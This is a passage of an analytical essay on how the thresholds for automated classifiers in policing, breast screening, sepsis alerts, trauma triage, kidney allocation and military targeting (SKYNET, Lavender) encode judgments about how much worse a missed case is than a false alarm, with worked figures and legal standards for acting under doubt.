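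Forces use software from different companies, and the laboratory warns that scores from different algorithms are not comparable. The 0.64 for live cameras is not a laxer standard than the 0.80 for database searches, because the first applies to NEC's software and the second to Cognitec's. Essex Police, which uses software from a third company, Corsight, paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), although its published accuracy figure had been 99.9997%. Requiring every force to use the same score would therefore not protect the public equally. A rule about error rates would come closer, if forces measured them on similar pictures and databases of similar size.

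On 4 November 2026, the government announced its plans for a law. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and duties for the police, and a new independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. This body will be able to halt the use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police will also have to show evidence from independent tests that their software is not biased by age, sex or race. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, has warned that important details are still unresolved.

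One of those details is what counts as evidence of no bias. The Home Office describes Idemia's planned replacement for Cognitec's software as having no statistically significant bias at suitable settings. But statistical significance depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the difference. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's false alarm rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White women, and the laboratory judged the variation between groups too small to be significant. The old software could therefore have passed the same test for false alarms, though at a threshold the police may well have thought too high.

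Idemia's software may still be much better, which would let the police find more people with fewer false alarms in every group. The Home Office expects to make the software available to forces in 2027. Its scores will not be comparable with Cognitec's, so the police will have to choose a new threshold.

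## Medical screening and triage

National breast screening programmes strike very different balances between false alarms and missed cancers. Agreeing on how to weigh the two errors ought to be easier in screening than in police searches, because the same person is at risk of both.

### Recall rates in different countries

Radiologists examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and recall her for more tests if they see something suspicious. Two radiologists read each examination in most European programmes, but usually only one does in the United States. A recall that finds no cancer is a false alarm. The figures below are per 1,000 women screened.

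| | Recalled | Cancers found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 19 | 5.0 | 14 | 26% |
| Germany | 38 | 5.7 | 33 | 15% |
| Australia (first screens only) | 97 | 8.9 | 88 | 9% |
| United States | 116 | 5.1 | 111 | 4% |

The Swedish row covers the women who had ordinary screening in the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The German row is the standard-reading group in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The Australian row comes from one service in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*. These were first screens, which produce more recalls everywhere because radiologists have no earlier images for comparison. The American row uses national benchmarks for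 2007 to 2013, which Lehman and colleagues published in 2017.

The false alarms add up over a lifetime of screening. Hubbard and colleagues estimated in 2011 that 61% of American women screened every year for ten years would have at least one false alarm, and that 7% would receive an unnecessary biopsy recommendation. At Sweden's false alarm rate of 1.5%, ten screens would give about 14% of women at least one false alarm, if the risk at each screen were independent.

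The benefit to American women is harder to measure. The detection rate was 87% in the American benchmarks and 74% in the Swedish group, but the comparison overstates the American advantage because missed cancers were counted for only one year after a clear result in the American data and for about two years in the Swedish data. Taken at face value, American rates would find 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 Swedish women and cause 96 more false alarms, or about 109 for each extra cancer. Only someone with a cost ratio (k) above 109 should prefer the American rates, and the true threshold is probably higher. Fear of lawsuits may explain part of the difference between the two countries' practices, since patients are more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over an unnecessary recall.

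### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It assigned about 106,000 Swedish women either to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe using software that scores each examination from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations receive each whole-number score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The team also flagged the top 1%, using a cut-off of 9.8 based on the spread of scores among local women, and told radiologists to recall everyone in that group except obvious false alarms.

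Both cut-offs were therefore based on a share of the workload rather than a comparison of harms. The shares drifted slightly. In the first 40,000 AI-supported examinations, 7.2% scored 10 and 1.2% were in the top group. The software's scores guided radiologists' attention, but radiologists still chose the threshold for a recall. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the top group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

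Lång and colleagues expected the scores to change that threshold too. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms if they knew an examination was low-risk and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk. A fixed probability threshold requires this adjustment, because the same faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a high-risk examination.

The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues with the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screenings, after a negative result.

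| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms, so it is better under almost any weighting of missed cancers against false alarms. The programme moved to a better ROC curve instead of choosing a different threshold on the old one. It could have used some of that improvement to reduce false alarms, but it used nearly all of it to find more cancers and save radiologists' time.

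The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never. The AI group also had more in situ cancers (68 against 45), which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these would never have caused harm. A woman treated for one of these harmless cancers counts as a true positive, although she has suffered far more than a woman with an ordinary false alarm. But about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, which are more likely to become dangerous.

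The trial's designers made another value judgment when they defined success. They would accept AI-supported reading as no worse if it caused at most 20% more interval cancers, a margin they chose after "considering the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". At the standard group's rate, 20% is about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. AI-supported reading saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. That is about 52 hours of a radiologist's time at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. The trial's results were much better than this limit, and they rule out an increase of more than about 18% with the usual confidence. Still, a reader who thinks that saving 52 hours doesn't justify a delayed cancer diagnosis should have wanted a stricter test.

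Other projects often take their weighting of false alarms against missed cases from past practice. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine software with radiologists, found that studies of AI triage each set the threshold to keep the programme's historical detection rate. Doing so also keeps much of the old balance between errors, whether or not anyone had considered that balance. Where software replaced one of the two readers, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The largest rises came from recalling every woman whom either reader flagged.

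The software's own threshold needs particular care. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and found that software working alone detected 73% of cancers with a false alarm rate of 7.6%, about five times the rate in either group of the Swedish trial. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a British project in which Google researchers set the threshold separately at each of five screening services. When they ran the system on current examinations at 12 London sites, without letting it affect care, the images differed from the historical ones. According to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*, the software exceeded its target recall rate and still recalled more women than human readers did after the researchers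 adjusted it.

Adjusting a threshold to hit a recall target again lets a budget determine how heavily missed cases count against false alarms. This is a sensible precaution when a new system might overwhelm a clinic, but it can't show whether the target is right. People can also overrule the software. Xi and Golden report that in a related study of about 45,600 women, panels of human readers rejected the software's correct recommendation to recall 93 women with cancer.

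A larger British trial, EDITH, began recruiting in November 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and use four AI systems, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Each system will need its own threshold.

### How many false alarms women accept

In a survey published in 2000, Schwartz and colleagues asked 479 American women how many false alarms were reasonable for each life that mammography saves. 63% accepted 500 or more, and 37% accepted 10,000 or more. Women who had had a false alarm themselves were just as tolerant, with 39% accepting 10,000 or more.

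These answers are not cost ratios, because finding a cancer through screening usually does not save a life. Some women would have survived anyway, and others die despite early treatment. If screening saves one life for every 20 cancers it finds, 500 false alarms per life saved equals 25 per cancer found. American practice, at about 22 per cancer, would fall just within that limit, and Swedish practice, at about three, far within it.

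The survey also asked about totals for a whole programme, while the choice of threshold depends on the women who only just qualify for recall. A programme could average 25 false alarms per cancer detected and still cause 200 for each additional cancer detected at its threshold. A woman who accepts the average might well reject the trade-off at the threshold. Blackstone's ratio of errors differs from a standard of proof in the same way.

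The women may not have weighed the two errors at all. Most (62%) did not want to consider false alarms when deciding about screening, and only 8% thought mammography could harm a woman without breast cancer. Someone who believes false alarms are harmless has no reason to limit them. The survey is good evidence that American women wanted screening despite false alarms, but weak evidence for any particular k.

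In 2015, Van den Bruel and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in Britain about a more serious harm, overdetection, which means finding and treating cancers that would never have caused trouble. Depending on the cancer and the benefit described, the median person accepted between 113 and 313 such cases per 1,000 people screened. But 4% to 7% of respondents would accept none, and 7% to 14% would accept overdetection in everyone screened. Because opinions differ this much, any shared threshold will suit some patients badly.

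### Preventive drugs above a risk of 1.66%

Women without breast cancer can take drugs such as tamoxifen to lower their chance of developing it. Dominitz and Manski note that in 2009 the American Society of Clinical Oncology advised doctors to consider a drug when a woman's predicted risk over five years exceeded 1.66%. That threshold implies that a missed case is about 59 times as bad as a false alarm, almost the same ratio as for the 0.017 threshold discussed earlier.

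The 1.66% threshold began as an entry requirement for the American trial that tested tamoxifen for prevention in the 1990s. The trial admitted women aged 35 to 59 if their predicted risk was at least 1.66%, the average risk for a woman of 60. Tamoxifen roughly halved the number of invasive breast cancers among the women admitted, which is a good reason to think it works above that threshold. But the result gives no reason to think that the benefits begin to outweigh the harms at 1.66% rather than at 1% or 4%.

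The ratio of 59 also understates how bad cancer has to be for the threshold to make sense. Because tamoxifen prevents only about half of cancers, a woman who would have developed one gains, on average, only half of what avoiding it is worth. If D is the harm of taking the drug and H is the harm of the cancer, treatment is worthwhile when

risk × 0.49 × H ≥ D

At a risk of 1.66%, the two sides are equal when H is about 123 times D. The drug causes hot flushes in some women and a blood clot or cancer of the womb in a few, so reasonable people could put the ratio of H to D above or below 123.

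Gail and colleagues did weigh the outcomes explicitly in 1999, giving life-threatening events such as invasive breast cancer, stroke and hip fracture a weight of 1, and severe events such as a clot in a leg vein a weight of 0.5. The breast cancer risk at which tamoxifen did more good than harm depended on a woman's age, her race and whether she still had a womb. Older women needed a higher risk to benefit, because they were more likely to have a stroke or a clot. This supports Dominitz and Manski's complaint that guidelines use one conventional threshold for patients who differ. The US Preventive Services Task Force later suggested 3% as a level at which women were likely to benefit, which roughly halves the implied ratio.

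### Trauma triage

Ambulance crews have minutes to decide whether an injured person should go to a specialist trauma centre. Under-triage means taking a seriously injured person to an ordinary hospital, which is a missed case. Over-triage means taking someone with minor injuries to the trauma centre, which costs money, lengthens some journeys and occupies a team that another patient may need.

In its 2014 standards, the American College of Surgeons set a target of at most 5% under-triage and considered 25% to 35% over-triage acceptable. The under-triage target reflects a belief that misses are worse than false alarms. How much worse depends on how over-triage is defined, and researchers have used two definitions. One is the share of people without serious injuries who go to a trauma centre, which is the false alarm rate. The other is the share of trauma-centre patients who turn out not to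 be seriously injured, which is 100% minus precision.

The table applies both definitions to 10,000 injured people, 3.1% of them seriously injured. It assumes an over-triage rate of 35% and scores that follow a bell curve. The last row shows what crews achieved in 2011, according to a study of 44 American ambulance agencies that Newgard and colleagues published in 2016.

| | Misses | False alarms | Implied cost ratio |
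|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, with over-triage as the false alarm rate | 16 | about 3,390 | about 110 |
| Targets, with over-triage as the share of trauma-centre patients | 16 | about 160 | about 12 |
| Actual practice | 105 | about 1,180 | about 17 |

The same two percentages can therefore mean that a miss is 110 times as bad as a false alarm or only 12 times as bad, depending on how they are read. The second reading also assumes that people can judge injuries at the roadside far more accurately than they really can.

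The crews identified 66% of seriously injured people, well below the 95% target. They were applying a national checklist, so the ratio of 17 doesn't necessarily reflect their own view. They couldn't have met both targets just by being more cautious. If their judgments followed the bell curves, they would have had to send 52% of everyone else to a trauma centre to identify 95% of the seriously injured. The checklist identified 87% of seriously injured children but only 52% of seriously injured older adults, perhaps because a simple fall can badly injure an older person without producing the obvious signs.

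### Sepsis alerts and alarm fatigue

Hospital experience with low thresholds for sepsis alarms has been discouraging. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in treatment can be fatal. A false alarm seems minor by comparison, because a nurse or doctor only has to look at the patient, and this reasoning favours a low threshold.

In a 2021 study, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis developed, missed 1,709, and raised 6,128 false alarms. Using the alerts was therefore better than having none only if k, the harm of a missed case relative to that of a false alarm, was above about 7. But doctors had already recognised many of the cases, and the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. If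 alerts could help only those patients, and all other alerts were wasted effort, k had to be above 37.

Epic's sepsis model performed poorly partly because it learned from what doctors were already doing. Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The last figure is barely better than chance, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Epic revised the model in 2022, changing its definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Hospitals that adopt the new version have to choose a new threshold.

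Alerts can still save lives. In a randomised trial reported in 2024, Arabi and colleagues introduced a much simpler alert on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert went off when a patient had two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion), and about 15% of patients triggered it. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by 15% after adjustment for other differences, including when each ward began using the alert. This fall in deaths is stronger evidence than any detection rate because it reflects what staff did in response to the alerts.

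Staff become less likely to act on alerts as they receive more of them, an effect called alarm fatigue. A 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues found that each additional electronic reminder about a patient made primary care clinicians 30% less likely to accept one. Alarm fatigue violates the cost formula's assumption that a false alarm harms only the person it concerns and the staff who check it.

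Suppose the classifier in the running example sends alerts about 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis. Staff respond to 90% of alerts at threshold B and 60% at threshold A, and the response rate falls steadily as the number of alerts rises. These rates are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| | Threshold A | In between | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the threshold | 1% | 3.5% | 7% |
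| Alerts | 1,080 | about 450 | 268 |
| Sepsis patients flagged | 90 | about 78 | 70 |
| Alerts that staff respond to | 60% | about 83% | 90% |
| Sepsis patients treated | 54 | about 65 | 63 |

Threshold A flags the most patients with sepsis but results in the fewest of them being treated. The best threshold in this example is about 3.5%, where an extra alert is just as likely to catch a patient with sepsis as to make staff overlook one. This holds even for someone who thinks a false alarm does no harm in itself. Under the original formula, that person would flag everybody.

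The harm of a false alarm (F) therefore includes a small share of the harm of a miss, and that share depends on the number of other alerts. If a hospital asks its doctors how bad each error is, one patient at a time, their answers will leave this out. It would do better to measure how response rates change with the number of alerts, and then count the patients treated at each threshold.

The effect also occurs outside wards. In a 2002 review of terrorist bombings, Frykberg found that death rates among the critically injured rose with over-triage, presumably because less urgent patients crowded the hospitals. In breast screening, Miglioretti and colleagues found in 2024 that American women were less likely to return for their next mammogram after a false alarm. Their return rate was two percentage points lower if they had needed only extra images, and ten points lower if they had needed a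 biopsy.

### Which kidneys should leave the queue

In the United States, an organisation that recovers a kidney from a dead donor offers it to patients in a fixed order of priority. The kidney deteriorates with the delay from each refusal. Nearly 30% of recovered kidneys were never transplanted in 2023, although many had probably been usable. To avoid wasting a kidney, the organisation can skip down the list to somebody likely to accept it, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

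In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), Pollack, Daillak and colleagues trained models on about 100,000 kidneys to predict which would be accepted within 100 offers. If a positive case is a kidney that would not be accepted in that many offers, a miss leaves a hard-to-place kidney in the ordinary queue, and a false alarm takes an easy-to-place one out of it. The researchers weighted a miss at 1 and a false alarm at β, so k is 1/β. They tested seven values of β from 0.1 to 9, which put k between 10 and 1/9.

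The main results use a β of 0.5, which means that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. A kidney leaves the queue when its chance of early acceptance is below 2/3, so its chance of being hard to place is above 1/3. In a separate analysis of the better kidneys, those outside the bottom 15% or so on a standard quality index, the most accurate model flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 that were hard to place and 1,870 of the 13,612 that were not. A threshold on the quality index alone found 485 fewer hard-to-place kidneys and raised 1,111 more false alarms, so the model is better however misses are weighed against false alarms.

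The value judgment matters more for individual kidneys. One of the study's rules gives middling-to-poor kidneys from certain donors a 49.9% to 66.3% chance of early acceptance. At the chosen ratio, such a kidney leaves the queue. If skipping the queue unnecessarily were twice as bad as a miss, the threshold would be 1/3 and the kidney would stay. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 1/2, just above the bottom of the range.

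Pollack and colleagues handle that last situation sensibly, using two simple models that each give a range for the chance of early acceptance. A model recommends an action only if its whole range is on one side of the threshold. A person reviews the case if neither model makes a recommendation or if the two disagree, which happened for 6.5% of kidneys. The average penalty for errors was about 9% higher than the most accurate model's, a modest increase. But which cases are too close to call depends on the threshold, so a different β would send different kidneys for review.

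Pollack and colleagues describe their ratio as valuing a kidney saved from discard at twice the benefit of keeping to the queue. But their positive cases are kidneys still unplaced after 100 offers, and only about 58% of those were eventually discarded. If a late transplant does no harm, a k of 2 for each hard-to-place kidney treats losing a kidney as about 3.4 times as bad as an unfair skip. That may still be too low, because a transplant can add years to somebody's life, while a patient who is passed over may soon get another offer.

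The models flagged about 70% of the better-quality kidneys that had been discarded, but a flagged kidney is saved only if someone accepts it. Skipping the list has also favoured some social groups in the past, and a β that is the same for every skip can't reflect that. The models also learned from surgeons' past refusals, which may have been too cautious. When Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent check 113 of the models' rules against medical research, it suggested reversing eight, mostly because kidneys with a recent injury often do well after transplant.

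The paper does not ask people for their own ratio, leaving that to future work. Results for several values of β are a good substitute for now, because readers with a different view can see what would change.

### When patients can have their own thresholds

A woman deciding whether to take tamoxifen can set her own threshold by weighing the two possible mistakes. Suppose her risk is 2%. If she thinks that going untreated and developing cancer would be 100 times as bad as taking the drug needlessly, her threshold is about 1% and she should take it. If she thinks it would be only 30 times as bad, her threshold is about 3.2% and she shouldn't. Her choice has little effect on other people, so there is little reason for a guideline to impose a 1.66% threshold on every woman. The guideline can state the risks, and a doctor can help her apply her own values.

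Mammography allows less choice. A clinic could in principle ask each woman how readily she wants to be recalled, but every recall takes up appointments that others need. In practice, a woman with a low k can apply a stricter threshold than the clinic's by declining further tests, but a woman with a high k can't demand tests that the clinic doesn't offer. This is a reason to set the shared threshold somewhat lower than the average woman would choose, if there is capacity. It is also a reason to tell women who are recalled how likely cancer is, rather than only that their result is "abnormal", so that they can apply their own thresholds.

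Personal thresholds do not work when places are scarce. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial in which software selected 1,315 women who had clear mammograms but a high predicted risk. Some of them had an MRI scan, which shows cancers that mammograms miss. Over 27 months, late detection (an interval cancer, an invasive tumour over 15 mm or spread to the lymph nodes) affected 4.8 per 1,000 women with the scan and 26.1 per 1,000 without it, or one late detection avoided for every 47 scans. There were probably only about 20 late detections, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

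Who gets a scan seems to matter a great deal. The women with scans had 19.4 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or one avoided for every 52 scans. In DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that chose women by breast density, the reduction was 4.1 per 1,000, or one for every 244. The two trials differed in other ways, but if most of the gap comes from selection, each scan given to a worried woman at low risk could have done several times as much good for someone else. Patients would also have an incentive to exaggerate their k if a high one moved them up the queue.

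Sepsis alerts need a shared threshold because an alert for one patient makes staff slower to respond to the next. A family that asked for a more sensitive alarm would take attention that other patients depend on. In trauma care, it may be impossible to ask patients or families what they prefer, because the patient is unconscious or the crew has no time.

The kidney waiting list is the clearest case. A patient can refuse a particular kidney, but a decision to skip down the list affects everyone on it, and their interests conflict. Patients near the top lose most from an unnecessary skip, while those further down have more to gain from kidneys that would otherwise be thrown away. A single ratio has to apply to all of them, even if none of them agrees with it.

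## Military targeting

A false alarm can lead an army to kill a civilian, who had no say over the threshold. A miss leaves an enemy fighter free to kill soldiers or civilians. Armies publish almost nothing about the scores they use, so most of the public evidence comes from one leaked set of slides and a few anonymous officers.

### SKYNET and the 55 million phones

In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using phone records to try to find al-Qaeda couriers. Its slides, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015), describe a search through about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan. The agency knew the phones of seven couriers and looked for others whose owners travelled and made calls in similar ways.

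To test their methods, analysts left out one courier at a time, trained a classifier on the rest and compared the omitted courier's score with those of 100,000 random phones. They assumed none of the random phones belonged to a courier. The slides give the false alarm rate at the threshold that misses half the couriers. The last column applies that rate to all 55 million identifiers.

| Method | False alarm rate | False alarms |
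|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra training examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also arrives at 99,000. The best method is about 2,500 times better than the first, and its false alarm rate corresponds to wrongly flagging only eight of the 100,000 test phones. But couriers are extremely rare. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the best method would find 500 of them, and about 10% of the phones it flagged would be couriers' phones. If only 100 belonged to couriers, that share would fall to about 1%.

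The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate because it is estimated from only seven people. If a threshold found four of the seven, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 80%.

The analysts also found that the agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, when chance would have produced fewer than one. They took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The overlap shows that the classifier could find the kind of phone that already interested the agency, which isn't quite the same as finding couriers. One of the top scorers was apparently Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist whom the slides list as a member of al-Qaeda, a claim he has denied. A reporter who travels to meet militants may leave much the same phone records as a courier, and no threshold on those records could separate the two.

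The slides don't show that anyone was killed because of a score. They describe the results as preliminary, and Popular Science notes that nobody outside the agency knows whether it refined the method or dropped it. If there were 1,000 couriers, the best method would raise about nine false alarms for each courier it found. That ratio might be acceptable if a flag led an analyst to spend ten minutes on the phone's records, but it would be indefensible if a flag led to a missile strike.

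### What officers said about Lavender

*'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, is the main source on the Israeli system of the same name. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of them said it marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

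A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., described 37,000 as a peak. B. said the number kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar". On days when too few people had high enough ratings, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without looking at the intelligence behind each name. B. reported spending about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, checking only that the target was male.

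Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims itself, reports that +972 shared its material with the Guardian before publication. The Guardian's account, as relayed by Ynetnews, also includes the random sample and the 90% figure. Because the +972 and Guardian reports share their sources, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claim. It told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers may attack. IDF directives require an analyst to examine each target independently.

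There is some evidence against the denial besides the six officers' accounts. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the commander of the army's data science and AI centre, who described a system for finding "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the commander said, adding that people make the final decisions. The army had used that system in May 2021. The lecture is good evidence that the army has had a tool of this kind, but not of how officers used one two years later.

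It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. B. spoke of thousands. Another officer said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks into the war. No public evidence links any strike to a particular score.

### What "90% accurate" means

The 90% figure is precision, the share of marked people who were affiliated with Hamas. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. If the sample had 300 people, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 2,400 and 5,000.

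A bigger problem is that precision changes with the threshold, and the officers said the threshold moved. Suppose the army took its sample when the list had 20,000 names, then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 more, of whom only 60% were militants. The full list would contain 8,800 wrongly marked people, or 24%. These figures are invented, but lowering a threshold usually reduces precision, as it did in the running example.

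As in breast screening, the implied cost ratio (k) depends on the people who only just reached the threshold, not on the average. If those people had a 60% chance of being militants, k would be about 0.67. Calculating k from the 90% average instead would give about 0.11 and make the army look much more careful.

The figure also depends on what counts as a positive case. One officer who had worked with the data scientists said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. The sample reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, but a person can be affiliated with Hamas without being a lawful target. If one in ten of the names counted as correct belonged to such people, about 7,000 of the 37,000 names would be wrong, including those already counted as errors.

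Lawyers disagree about which members of an organised armed group are lawful targets. The IDF includes all of them. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes only those who have a continuous combat function. The same target list therefore has lower precision under the ICRC's definition than under the IDF's, even if nobody disputes the facts about the people on it.

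None of this shows how many militants Lavender missed. Assuming 33,300 of the names were right, the miss rate was 17% if Gaza had 40,000 militants and 45% if it had 60,000.

An army could make the same results sound far better by reporting errors as police forces do for live cameras, as a share of everyone scanned. Wrongly marking 3,700 people out of 2.3 million is an error rate of 0.16%, almost the same as SKYNET's 0.18%. But at that rate SKYNET would have been wrong about more than 99% of the phones it flagged, a far larger share than in Gaza, because couriers were much rarer in Pakistan than militants were in Gaza. The risk to a man in Gaza who was not a militant was also higher than 0.16%. It was about 0.7% if nearly everyone marked was an adult man.

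### What the law says about doubt

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting victims of war, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but many lawyers think this rule binds every country as customary law.

Taken literally, the rule would set the threshold at 100%, and soldiers could hardly ever attack anyone. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have never fought that way. The treaty's drafters left open how much doubt is too much, and states and experts have since given different answers. The answers below come from Schmitt and Schauss and from *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a Just Security article by the legal philosopher Adil Haque.

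| Who | When doubt rules out an attack |
|---|---|
| The Netherlands | Whenever there is any uncertainty |
| France and the United Kingdom | When doubt is substantial, unless holding fire would endanger troops or the military situation |
| ICRC | It depends on the intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do to either side |
| Expert manual on air and missile warfare | When a reasonable attacker would hold back |

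None of these versions specifies a number. The Dutch version comes closest, because it leaves no room for weighing one error against the other. The French and British version allows a lower threshold when soldiers are in danger, which is equivalent to raising k.

The Red Cross's guidance on how certain an attacker must be is nearly the expected-cost rule, but it oddly adds that the standard must reflect the certainty "that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". Under the expected-cost rule, poor intelligence means that fewer people reach the threshold, but it doesn't lower the threshold. An army that can't be more than 60% sure that anyone is a lawful target can't use that limit to justify attacking people at 60%.

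From 2015, the US Law of War Manual said that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status, a position that leading experts called a "clear error", according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). In July 2023 the US Department of Defense changed the manual, which now describes a legal duty to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This changes the default, but "indicates" could mean almost any probability. A footnote adds that the presumption does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat, according to another post in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series.

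American policy has sometimes been stricter than American law. Rules for ground troops in Afghanistan and Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, both that the target was correct and that no non-combatant would be hurt. But one officer might take near certainty to mean 95% and another 99%. If each officer killed 1,000 people who only just met their reading of the standard, the first would kill about 50 by mistake and the second about ten.

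Schmitt and Schauss describe a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn to borrow standards from American search law. Attacking an obvious military target would require only reasonable suspicion. Attacking an object that civilians normally use would require probable cause, and attacking a civilian who has joined the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence. Outside active hostilities, attackers would need something like clear and convincing proof. Only "preponderance" has an agreed numerical meaning, which is more than 50%.

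Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because armies don't choose targets that way. They present their own approach in formulas but decline to put numbers in them. Their caution is understandable for a soldier who has seconds to judge a figure digging beside a road. It is less convincing for software that scores a whole population, because the software can't run until someone chooses a number.

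### The duty to check

Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever the classifier's score. Even if someone has a 99% chance of being a fighter, attackers must check again if there is time.

By the officers' account, checking all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours. Half an hour on each would have taken 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could do in about 23 eight-hour days. If the longer checks had caught all 3,700 mistakes, they would have taken five hours of work for each person wrongly marked. One officer told +972 that it wasn't worth investing "manpower and time" in a junior militant. That may be true of the militant, but the extra time would have been meant to protect people who weren't militants.

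The only check that B. described was for the target's sex. It could catch cases where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not those where he had given it to his son or brother, and B. said that most of the mistakes were of that kind. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that analysts should corroborate an identification with other kinds of intelligence unless certainty is close to 100%. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the press reports with the army's account, concludes that killing someone solely because of the system's output would be "reckless and undeniably criminal".

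Longer surveillance is useful only if it could change the decision to strike. In September 2015, American-led coalition aircraft bombed two homes in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four members of the Razzo family. Analysts had watched 95 minutes of drone footage, which showed men opening a gate for cars. They treated this as "access control" at an Islamic State site. They saw no weapons, but reasoned that fighters would hide theirs. Haque objects in Just Security that men open gates at ordinary houses too. The likelihood ratio of that evidence, the quantity used in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, was about 1, so it should not have made the analysts more certain.

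Armies may also not find out how often they are wrong. Haque cites an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who visited the sites of over 100 coalition strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of those civilians were near a real target, so the one-in-five figure isn't a false alarm rate. But an army that misses most of the civilian deaths it causes can't tell whether it is right nine times in ten when it is 90% sure of a target.

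### How sure one must be before killing

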